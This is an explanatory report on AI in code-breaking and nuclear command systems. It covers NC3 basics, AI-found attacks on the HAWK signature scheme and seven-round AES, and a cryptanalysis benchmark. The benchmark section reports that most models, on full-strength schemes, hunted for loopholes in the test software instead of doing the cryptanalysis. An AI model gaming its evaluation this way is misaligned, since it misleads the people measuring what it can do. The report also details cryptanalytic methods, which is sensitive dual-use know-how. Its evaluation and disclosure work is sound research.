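# AI in state code-breaking and military systems, and the risk to encryption and nuclear command

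## What encryption and nuclear command protect

States use artificial intelligence to look for weaknesses in encryption, sort intelligence, plan and conduct military operations, and modernise the systems that control their nuclear weapons. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The two overlap because a government must stop others from reading, blocking or faking the orders it sends to missile crews.

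### One message between two military sites

An officer at a radar station reports to headquarters that an aircraft is heading south. A foreign intelligence service may be tapping the cables and satellite links that carry the report, so the station's equipment encrypts it with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key at both sites. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. AES splits the text into 128-bit blocks and puts each block through ten or more rounds of substitution and mixing, adding material from the key in every round. Headquarters can reverse these steps because it has the key, but the traffic looks like noise to anyone without it.

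Both sites need the same AES key. A courier could carry it, but public-key cryptography makes the trip unnecessary. Headquarters generates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The station's equipment generates a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it over the open line. Only the private key can recover the secret, from which both sites then derive their AES key. Cryptographers call this a key encapsulation mechanism. In an older method, Diffie–Hellman, each side arrives at a shared secret by combining its own secret number with a value the other has sent. The equipment could in principle encrypt everything with public keys, but those operations are slow, so it uses them to agree on a key and encrypts the bulk of the traffic with AES.

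An enemy who controls the line could still swap headquarters' public key for his own and read everything, or send a false report. Digital signatures protect against both. The station computes a number from the message and a private signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits. Changing even one letter of the report makes the check fail. Headquarters signs its public key in the same way, and the station checks the signature before using the key.

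An enemy who breaks AES or the key agreement can read the report. He can also record the traffic and decrypt it years later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Breaking the signature doesn't let him read anything new, but it does let him forge a report or an order that the other site accepts as genuine.

### How much work an attack takes

Cryptographers rate a scheme by its security level, which is n bits when the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. For a good symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key, the best known attack is hardly faster than trying the 2^128 possible keys one after another.

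A machine that performs a trillion (10^12) operations a second would need about 1.845 × 10^7 seconds, or about 214 days, to perform 2^64 (about 1.845 × 10^19) operations.

| Operations | In ordinary notation | Time at 10^12 operations a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2^38 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 0.27 seconds |
| 2^64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 214 days |
| 2^112 | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^14 years |
| 2^128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

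Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work. Using a million machines in parallel therefore offsets only about 20 bits. If each machine performs a trillion operations per second, together they finish 2^64 operations in 18 seconds, but 2^128 operations would take them about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

A key's length can be very different from its security level. RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, commonly has keys of 2,048 bits, yet Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, put the best attack on it by ordinary computers at about 2^112 operations, because there are much better ways to attack RSA than guessing the key. The security level depends on the best known attack, so it drops whenever someone finds a better one, sometimes without practical effect. The best published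 attack on the full AES-128, from 2011, takes about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128 and needs 2^88 blocks of known text encrypted under the same key. Cryptographers count that as a theoretical break, though nobody can carry it out.

### What a quantum computer would change

Public-key schemes rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA uses multiplication. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some searching. For a 617-digit number, the size of a 2,048-bit key, there is no practical way to do this on ordinary computers. Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many repetitions of a known step lead from a starting value to a given result. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could efficiently solve both factoring and the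 discrete logarithm problem, according to *Part 1*, a set of Rutgers University lecture notes on public-key cryptography.

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 and write down the remainders, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on. The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 to the power of two is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (Not every starting number works, so one may have to try another.) With a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, to run a calculation in which the wrong lengths cancel out and the right one remains.

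Nobody has a machine that can do this at the key sizes in use. Existing devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, by Żarski and colleagues' account, and those qubits make errors, so an attack would need many of them for each reliable qubit. The estimated number needed has been falling. For RSA-2048, they cite an earlier estimate of about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours, and a 2025 estimate of fewer than a million and under a week. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, but for a special type of qubit whose design suppresses one kind of error, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Elliptic curves look even weaker. For a 256-bit curve, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for a machine with half a million physical qubits, as the better understood engineering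 path, over designs that use fewer qubits but need much harder wiring between them. All these estimates are uncertain because they describe hardware that does not exist.

Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, the relevant quantum method, can search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps. This would take far longer than the 214 days in the table, because the steps must run one after another and each is a complete run of AES inside an error-corrected quantum computer. Even if each step took one microsecond, which is the length of a single error-correction cycle in these estimates and much too short for a run of AES, the search would take more than 580,000 years. Splitting it among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still approves AES-128, though several agencies recommend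 256-bit keys for information that must stay secret for a long time.

So the urgent work is on the public-key side. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attacks by quantum ones. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The two most relevant here are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on structured lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions with some extra algebraic regularity. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds, even with a quantum computer.

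ML-KEM and ML-DSA have not been broken, but they are trusted because nobody knows how to break them, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof. SIKE, a candidate based on different mathematics, was broken in 2022 by an attack that needed no quantum computer. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, withdrew it from NIST's process after two rounds of evaluation because a new attack had greatly weakened its security. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a quantum attack on the mathematics underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026, falls far short of breaking either scheme as used.

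### The five parts of nuclear command

*NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) counts nine states with nuclear weapons. The United States describes its command system in some detail. The system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that it is often called a patchwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

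Nuclear command starts with warning sensors. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that assessors look for the same event in two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault that produces a false signal in one is unlikely to produce a matching signal in the other. An officer also has to judge whether the warning is valid. For an attack on North America, that officer is the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command.

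Telephone lines, undersea cables, relay aircraft and satellites, including some owned by companies, carry that assessment up the chain of command and orders back down. The Department of Defense expects parts of this network to keep working through nuclear explosions and other parts to drop out for minutes or hours, so it keeps backups for almost everything. If an attack destroys the command centres at the Pentagon and in Nebraska, aircraft can take over, and one type, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles itself.

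In the United States, the President alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers join an emergency conference, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the President's order, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Nearly every nuclear-armed state gives this authority to a single head of state, according to a paper on command authority from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a President who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Critics of launching that early point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Defenders of the option answer that the President can also wait for more information, and that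 a President and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

The President's choice must then reach the crews as an order they will believe. The President reads out identifying codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", and officers at the Pentagon confirm them. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, sends the crews a message in a fixed format, and the crews authenticate it before they act. As the signature did for the radar station, authentication shows the crews who sent the order and that nobody has altered it.

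The final safeguards are the locks on the weapons and the crews who handle them. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, a permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorised code. The weapon also has internal switches that the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls stronglinks. One opens only when a person signals intent by entering a unique pattern of pulses, which the weapon is not allowed to store. Another opens only when the weapon senses that it is on its proper flight path. A third component, the weaklink, fails early in a fire or crash and leaves the weapon inoperable. The design rule limits the chance of accidental detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions and one in a million per serious accident. The department also screens everyone who works near the weapons and requires at least two qualified people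 to be present whenever anyone has access to one.

All five parts serve a requirement that specialists call "always/never": a weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and it must never detonate otherwise. The two goals conflict. Adding locks, or keeping weapons farther from the people who could fire them, makes an unauthorised launch less likely but gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the weapons before anyone can use them, according to another paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Giving field commanders the authority to launch has the opposite effect, and Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which do so early in a crisis endanger stability. An attacker could threaten "always" by jamming the line to a submarine, or "never" by forging an order.

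### Where AI enters

Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, intercept foreign communications and try to read them. Part of that work is cryptanalysis, the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic scheme without its key. The agencies also help protect their own governments' communications. For example, NSA (2022) announced the quantum-resistant algorithms that US networks carrying classified information will eventually have to use.

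These agencies, like armed forces, can now use frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that only answers questions can suggest an attack on a cipher or summarise intercepts. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. It might scan a network, write and run a program to exploit a weakness it found, and try something else if that fails.

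Three questions about such systems are easy to run together, and the answer to one settles little about the others.

To break the mathematics, an AI would have to recover the radar station's key, or forge its signature, from intercepted traffic and public keys alone, with far less work than the security level implies.

AI might be able to break the systems around the mathematics. An intruder can get the report without breaking AES, either by copying the key from the station's computer or by reading the report before the equipment encrypts it.

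Even if every cipher and lock holds, AI could mislead the people who decide. A President may act on false information from a sensor, an analyst's summary or a decision-support system (software that sorts information or proposes options to a human who decides). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the President, and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning. But a President with ten minutes to decide has little to go on except the warning.

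## How AI finds mathematical flaws in ciphers

Before language models, using machine learning against a cipher usually meant training a neural network on data the cipher had produced. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) credits Aron Gohr with starting the modern line of this work in 2019. He targeted Speck, a small NSA cipher, in a version that encrypts 32 bits at a time over 22 rounds.

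Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts two texts that differ in one chosen place and looks at how the results differ. A good cipher makes the final difference look random after enough rounds, but after only a few, some differences are still more common than they would be by chance. Gohr generated ten million pairs of ciphertexts, about half from plaintexts with the chosen difference and the rest from unrelated plaintexts. He trained a network to tell them apart by giving each pair a score between 0 and 1. The network was right about 93% of the time after five rounds of Speck and about 62% of the time after seven, compared with 50% for guessing.

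An attacker can make this weak signal useful by consulting the network many times. Given pairs encrypted with eight rounds, he guesses the 16 bits of key material used in the eighth round, undoes that round with the guess, and gives the results to the seven-round network. If the guess is right, the results are real seven-round output and score slightly high on average, but a wrong guess in effect scrambles the pairs further, so they score like random data. He combines the scores from many pairs to rank all 65,536 possible guesses, then tries the highest-ranked ones first. With some refinements, Gohr attacked 11 of Speck's 22 rounds in about 2^38 operations, compared with about 2^46 for the best earlier attack.

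In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues tried something similar on lattices, with an attack called SALSA. ML-KEM is based on a problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker is given many rows of random numbers. Each row comes with a result, calculated by multiplying the row by a secret list of numbers and adding a small error. SALSA trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the result from the row. If the predictions are roughly right, the network must contain some information about the secret. The attacker extracts it by feeding in rows with a single non-zero entry and seeing which ones change the prediction. The original version recovered secrets of up to 128 entries, of which at most four were ones and the rest zeros. There are only about 11 million such secrets, so an ordinary computer could try them all. Later versions went further, but still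 only against secrets that were mostly zeros. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a secret of 512 entries, more than two-thirds of them non-zero.

### Agents that do research

In both cases a person chose the attack and the network did one step of it. A language-model agent can do much more, because it can read the published papers, suggest an idea, write a program to test it and use the result to decide what to try next. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found this way with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's frontier models. Anthropic published both attacks on 28 July 2026.

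Several agents collaborated on the attack on HAWK, the signature scheme that its designers later withdrew. They worked in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, with access to cryptography papers, Python and the mathematics software Sage. They went through the literature, developed ideas, ran experiments and messaged one another. Two agents looked into the idea that became the attack. One dropped it early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed on it. The agents then wrote a program that ran the full attack to check that it recovered keys.

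### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme proposed in 2022, was attractive for its fast signing and small keys. By May 2026 it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine left in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The secret key is a set of short vectors, and the public key is a table of their inner products, which fix the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. In two dimensions, the secret vectors might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The inner product of the first with itself is 5, the second with itself is 2, and the first with the second is 3. The public key is therefore 5, 3 and 2, and an attacker has to find whole-number vectors that produce the same three numbers. Any that fit will work, because they can be used to sign as well as the originals. This example can be solved by hand in a minute, but HAWK-256, a small size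 that the designers offered as a challenge, has 512 dimensions. The two sizes meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, have 1,024 and 2,048.

Attackers repeatedly solve the shortest vector problem (finding the shortest vector in a lattice) in smaller dimensions. By a common rule of thumb, solving it once in dimension d takes about 2^(0.292d) operations, so halving the dimension halves the exponent. The best earlier attack on HAWK-256 needed dimension 211, where each solution takes about 2^62 operations.

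*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, explains the symmetry that the attack uses. The entries of HAWK's vectors are polynomials, such as a + bx + cx² + dx³ but with many more terms. Replacing x with −x gives a − bx + cx² − dx³, which changes the sign of only the odd terms. Applying this flip to the secret key, a matrix B, gives a second matrix, τ(B). The attack looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which turns B into τ(B).

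V is built from the secret key, which an attacker doesn't have, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come entirely from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original (256 instead of 512 for HAWK-256), and V is one of the smaller lattice's shortest vectors.

The rest of the attack uses existing tools. In 2023, Léo Ducas published an algorithm for lattices that are rotated copies of an ordinary square grid. It needs to solve the shortest vector problem in only about half the lattice's dimension. Applied directly to HAWK-256, it needs dimension 257, which is worse than the 211 needed by earlier attacks. The new lattice is close enough to a square grid for an adapted version of the algorithm to work, and this version needs only dimension 129.

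The last step, from V to a working key, comes from a 2025 paper, Van Gent and Pulles's *HAWK*, which showed that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security bits. The Hacker News reports that they said at the time that this did not affect HAWK. An attack still needed a symmetry that an attacker could find. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, and Straznickas and Weis say none had used the sign flip.

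| Size | Best earlier attack | New attack | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 2^62 | 2^38 | Operations for one shortest-vector calculation, by the rule of thumb |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | Logic gates for the whole attack |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | Logic gates for the whole attack |

Anthropic's announcement gives the fall for HAWK-256 as 2^64 to 2^38 operations, slightly more than in the paper. Counting logic gates instead gives 2^74 and 2^52 for a single calculation. At a trillion operations a second, 2^38 operations take about a quarter of a second, but the attack took a few hours on a 96-core server because the rule of thumb behind the 2^38 figure leaves out much of the work. Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on two keys from HAWK's key generator. Every attempt succeeded, and HAWK's software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

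They did not try HAWK-512. At a trillion operations a second, 2^108 operations would take about ten trillion years. Their more optimistic estimate, which relies on unproven assumptions about how well the methods perform, is 2^80.8, and none of these figures includes the cost of moving data in and out of memory. The attack also doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, as *Beyond LWE* (2026), a later paper on post-quantum assumptions, confirms. (The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 is a separate result.)

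Anthropic estimates that finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, not counting the researchers' time. The person running the agents had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice specialist. The company describes this person's role mostly as project management, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The paper's disclosure is a little vaguer, calling most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and describing the human contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the work.

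Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They reviewed the paper and helped identify which parts came from earlier work, which Straznickas and Weis say is harder when AI has done much of the research. The attack appeared on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the posting. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed most of the reason for choosing HAWK. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (October 2026) still lists HAWK as withdrawn. The withdrawal removed the only lattice scheme from that round of NIST's search.

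In its report on the second round, NIST had encouraged more analysis of the problem behind HAWK, while noting that earlier techniques did not seem to apply to it. Other researchers were also making progress. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, submitted two days after Anthropic's announcement, use a different method to reach dimension 193 for HAWK-256, which improves on Ducas's 257 but is still well above 129. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, claim a much stronger result, an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the key size, but it depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers.

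### Seven rounds of AES

The AES attack is harder to follow and matters less in practice. Cryptographers who can't break a full cipher often attack a version with fewer rounds, which they call a reduced-round attack. AES-128 has ten rounds, and Nasr and Carlini attack seven in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. Their attack improves on a 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, which takes time equivalent to 2^99 encryptions. Both assume the attacker can get the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing.

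The method, called meet-in-the-middle, uses 256 inputs that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value. Each input goes through four rounds of AES, and one byte of each result is written down. This list of 256 bytes could be any of 2^2048 lists, but in 2008 Demirci and Selçuk showed that at most 2^200 can occur, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list. Later researchers reduced this to 2^88 table entries in the attack that Nasr and Carlini started from.

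The attacker works out all the possible lists in advance and stores a fingerprint of each in an enormous table. He then takes real ciphertexts and guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds. He uses those guesses to undo one round at the start and two at the end, and rejects them if the fingerprint of the list in the middle isn't in the table.

Those guesses account for most of the online work. The 2013 attack tries 2^24 of them for each promising pair of texts, and one of the guessed bytes comes from the second-to-last round. An S-box, the substitution table that AES applies to every byte, lies between that byte and the middle of the cipher. The model found a way to look up the list without guessing the byte, a method Nasr and Carlini call a Möbius bridge.

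It works because the AES S-box is not an arbitrary table. It takes the reciprocal of a byte, in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers, and then applies a fixed linear scrambling and adds a constant. In this arithmetic, adding the same number twice gives zero, which makes it easy to cancel things:

- Each value that the attacker computes has the unknown key byte added to it. Adding two of these values together cancels the byte.
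- He undoes the linear scrambling and takes the reciprocal. This gives a number g, which the formula g = s²/d + s links to a number d that the attacker can calculate in advance for the table. The only unknown left is s, a single byte that is the same for the whole list.
- Adding two of the g's cancels the s at the end of the formula, and dividing one such sum by another cancels the s².

The result depends neither on s nor on the key byte, so the attacker can calculate it from the ciphertexts and find it in the table. (He doesn't know which entry in his list corresponds to which entry in the stored one, so the actual attack raises the sums to various powers and adds them up over all pairs before dividing.)

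A byte has 256 possible values, so the bridge cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. But each calculation is slow, and doing it the obvious way cancels the entire gain. The model found several shortcuts that reduce the total time to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts the operations. The claimed speed-up of 200 to 800 times comes from these figures.

People intervened less here than with HAWK, but they still had to push the model. Early runs ended with messages saying that AES was too well studied for there to be anything easy to find. A researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and the model rewrote its own set-up to search for new ideas. After it made some progress on six rounds, he told it to attack seven. Over the next three days it got three substantive prompts, all in effect telling it to keep going and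 aim higher, and one rejecting its proposal to switch to an easier cipher. The model came up with the idea for the bridge at the end of those three days and spent a few more refining it. In total, it produced about a billion tokens (word fragments) of output, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a blog post on the result, points out that the model worked inside a system the researchers had built and didn't choose to study AES.

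None of this helps anyone read AES traffic, because a machine encrypting a trillion texts a second would need more than a trillion years to produce the 2^105 texts the attack requires. Nasr and Carlini concede that the data is still the bottleneck, so this version is no improvement by the usual measure, the largest of time, data and memory. They also give a version that balances the three and lowers that measure from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about six.

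The three missing rounds are also a major obstacle, because the work required rises steeply with each round. The best known attacks take about 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven, according to Fluri and colleagues. The attacker also can't use the bridge again on another byte of the key, because it works only where a single S-box separates the unknown byte from the middle of the cipher. Every other guessed byte also passes through a step that mixes four bytes together.

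### Checking the results

Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations, so Nasr and Carlini had to check it in pieces. They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES, they used the secret key to choose a suitable starting text and built the one correct table entry directly instead of computing all 2^88. With this help, the attack recovered 50 keys out of 50. In another test, they tried all 2^32 possible values of four key bytes, and only the correct one matched. They also proved, in a form that a computer can check, that false matches are rare if the data from wrong guesses behaves randomly.

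The bridge is a short piece of algebra that any cryptographer can follow, so the remaining doubt is mostly about the size of the speed-up. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering that it isn't clear how real the speed-up is, since it exists only on paper. The idea has some outside support, because another group probably found it independently. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use the reciprocal inside the S-box to speed up the same 2013 attack. They submitted their paper the day after Anthropic's announcement, but it contains two other new techniques and they could not have written it in a day.

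The model took about a week to produce the AES attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month, and several hundred hours of work, to become confident that it was right. They weren't cryptographers, and they spent part of that time learning the subject and writing the paper. Green thinks that, for a while, checking results will normally take longer than producing them. In his experience, models are better at producing plausible results than real ones, and even a machine-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. The HAWK attack is easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

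Anthropic also announced two attacks in July for which it had not yet published papers. The first breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. It needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts, where the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs. This makes it practical enough that the researchers could test it by recovering a randomly chosen key. However, Anthropic gives the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another, and says that some keys are harder to recover without saying how many. The second is a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a runner-up in the competition that produced AES. Both results should count as preliminary, and neither comes close to breaking the full cipher.

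### A wider test

Two spectacular results are weak evidence of what models can do with a typical cipher. To measure that, Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 tasks, mostly from schemes submitted to four NIST competitions. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 with no known practical attack, apart from a few whose known attacks are too slow for the first tier. The models face each second-tier scheme at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains seven well-known ciphers, including AES, reduced to a number of rounds at which an attack exists on paper but nobody can run it.

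In each task, an agent gets the scheme's source code and can send queries to a separate program that holds the secret key. The agent must then submit an attack script, which the benchmark reruns with fresh keys. If random guessing could succeed half the time, the script must win 17 of 20 games. The agent gets two attempts and passes if either succeeds.

| Share of schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
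| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First tier (known practical attacks) | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Second tier, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Second tier, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Second tier, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Second tier, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks. Between them, the models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength, but only two of these attacks exploited a flaw in the design itself. Ten exploited bugs in the reference code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

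One of those was in SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. If the message and the accompanying data are both empty, SpoC skips its initial scrambling step. An attacker who makes one query with an empty message and one with a single block can learn the cipher's whole internal state as it stands after just one scrambling step. The attacker can then run that step backwards to reach a state that contains the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this independently, using the same two queries.

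The other was in KINDI, a public-key scheme whose designers had left out a computationally heavy safety check because they had a proof that it wasn't needed. The proof includes the false claim that only one ciphertext can decrypt to a given shared key. Slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key, and Mythos 5 used the scheme's responses to them to recover the secret. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. NIST had not selected either scheme.

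The high scores in the first tier are harder to interpret, because a model may be reproducing a published attack from its training data. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a useful check because the attack on it was published in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The agents had to recover a secret from calculations made with different public settings, and the task was harder with fewer settings. The simpler of the two published methods needs about 109 settings. Mythos 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded with 25 by using a different shortcut, so they were not just repeating the paper. But no model found the stronger published method, and none succeeded with 15 settings.

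The models failed more often at turning a weakness into a working program before time ran out than at spotting the weakness. None of them broke SIKE, although an attack that breaks it has been public since 2022. On the full-strength schemes, most of the models ended up looking for loopholes in the test software instead of studying the cipher.

### How much credit the AI deserves

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Its employees wrote both attack papers, and three of the benchmark's eight authors work there. The AES paper is self-published and has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*. Outsiders don't have to rely on Anthropic to confirm the HAWK attack, because its code is public and HAWK's own designers gave up on the scheme. But they have only the company's account of the cost,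 the hours and how little help the model had from people. Repeating the work with other models is also difficult. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the cryptanalysis tasks, and the team had access to Mythos 5 only through its co-authors at Anthropic.

Experts also disagree about what the HAWK attack shows about AI. Thomas Espitau of the security company PQShield, who has published research on HAWK, told Live Science that it was one of the most significant cryptanalytic results of the year, if not the most significant. Green calls it very meaningful because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, but considers the AES result a small increment. He thinks models can now understand, combine and extend existing attacks without detailed help. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, is less impressed. She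 told Live Science that perhaps a few dozen people seriously examine a scheme like HAWK, so beating two years of review "mostly reveals how thin that layer of review is".

Despite their differences, both say that the attack combined existing tools. Nearly all of the mathematics did come from earlier papers, apart from the sign flip and the lattice built from it. Faux thinks the real prospect is a model that does solid work on several thousand ciphers that nobody has had time to examine. The benchmark results are consistent with this, since both new design flaws were in schemes that had received little attention.

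If she is right, the most exposed schemes are the obscure and new ones, and AES is among the safest. Green gives another reason to expect this. Symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy and their designers can add rounds with little extra computation, while public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful that work. He thinks too few people have studied even the older public-key schemes to rule out better attacks.

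Slow checking is less of an obstacle for a state that wants to read another's messages than for academics. An intelligence agency with a program that recovers keys doesn't need a proof or peer review. It would also have good reason to keep the program secret, whereas HAWK's designers heard about the problem with their scheme a month before the public did.

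## The lattice findings and the government warnings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by its unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that in theory weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two days later the NSA warned that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption already in use. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice results.

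### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on learning with errors, the problem that SALSA attacked with a neural network. The problem is based on the equation b = As + e mod q, where A is a public table of random numbers, s is the secret list, e is a list of small errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q.

In this example, q = 17 and the secret s is (3, 5). The first row of A is (4, 7), and 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 47, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Adding an error of 1 gives 14.

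| Row of A (public) | Row times secret, mod 17 | Error | Entry of b (public) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 7) | 13 | +1 | 14 |
| (11, 2) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (6, 13) | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| (9, 5) | 1 | +1 | 2 |

Without the errors, anyone could solve the first two rows as simultaneous equations and get the secret, (3, 5). With the errors, the same calculation gives (1, 16). The attacker can tell this is wrong because it gives 10 for the third row, where the public value is 14, but he can't tell which rows to correct. In this small case he can try all 289 possible secrets, and only (3, 5) fits every row to within 1. ML-KEM uses q = 3,329, and even its smallest version has about 10^433 possible secrets.

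Anyone can use A and b to encrypt a bit for the person who holds s. The sender adds a few rows together. The first two, for example, give (15, 9) and 6 (14 + 9, mod 17). To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to the 6 and transmits (15, 9) and 14. The receiver multiplies (15, 9) by the secret s, gets 5, and subtracts it from 14. The errors make the result 9 instead of 8, but 9 is still much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the receiver reads the bit as 1.

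This is a lattice problem because the possible values of As, repeated every 17 steps in each direction, form a regular grid. The list b is a point close to the grid, and finding the nearest grid point reveals the secret.

### What structure adds

In an unstructured lattice, every entry of A is an independent random number. A structured lattice needs far fewer. The numbers 4, 7, 11 and 2, for example, are enough to fill a table of 16:

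| | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| −2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| −11 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| −7 | −11 | −2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. Multiplying by this table is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule x⁴ = −1.

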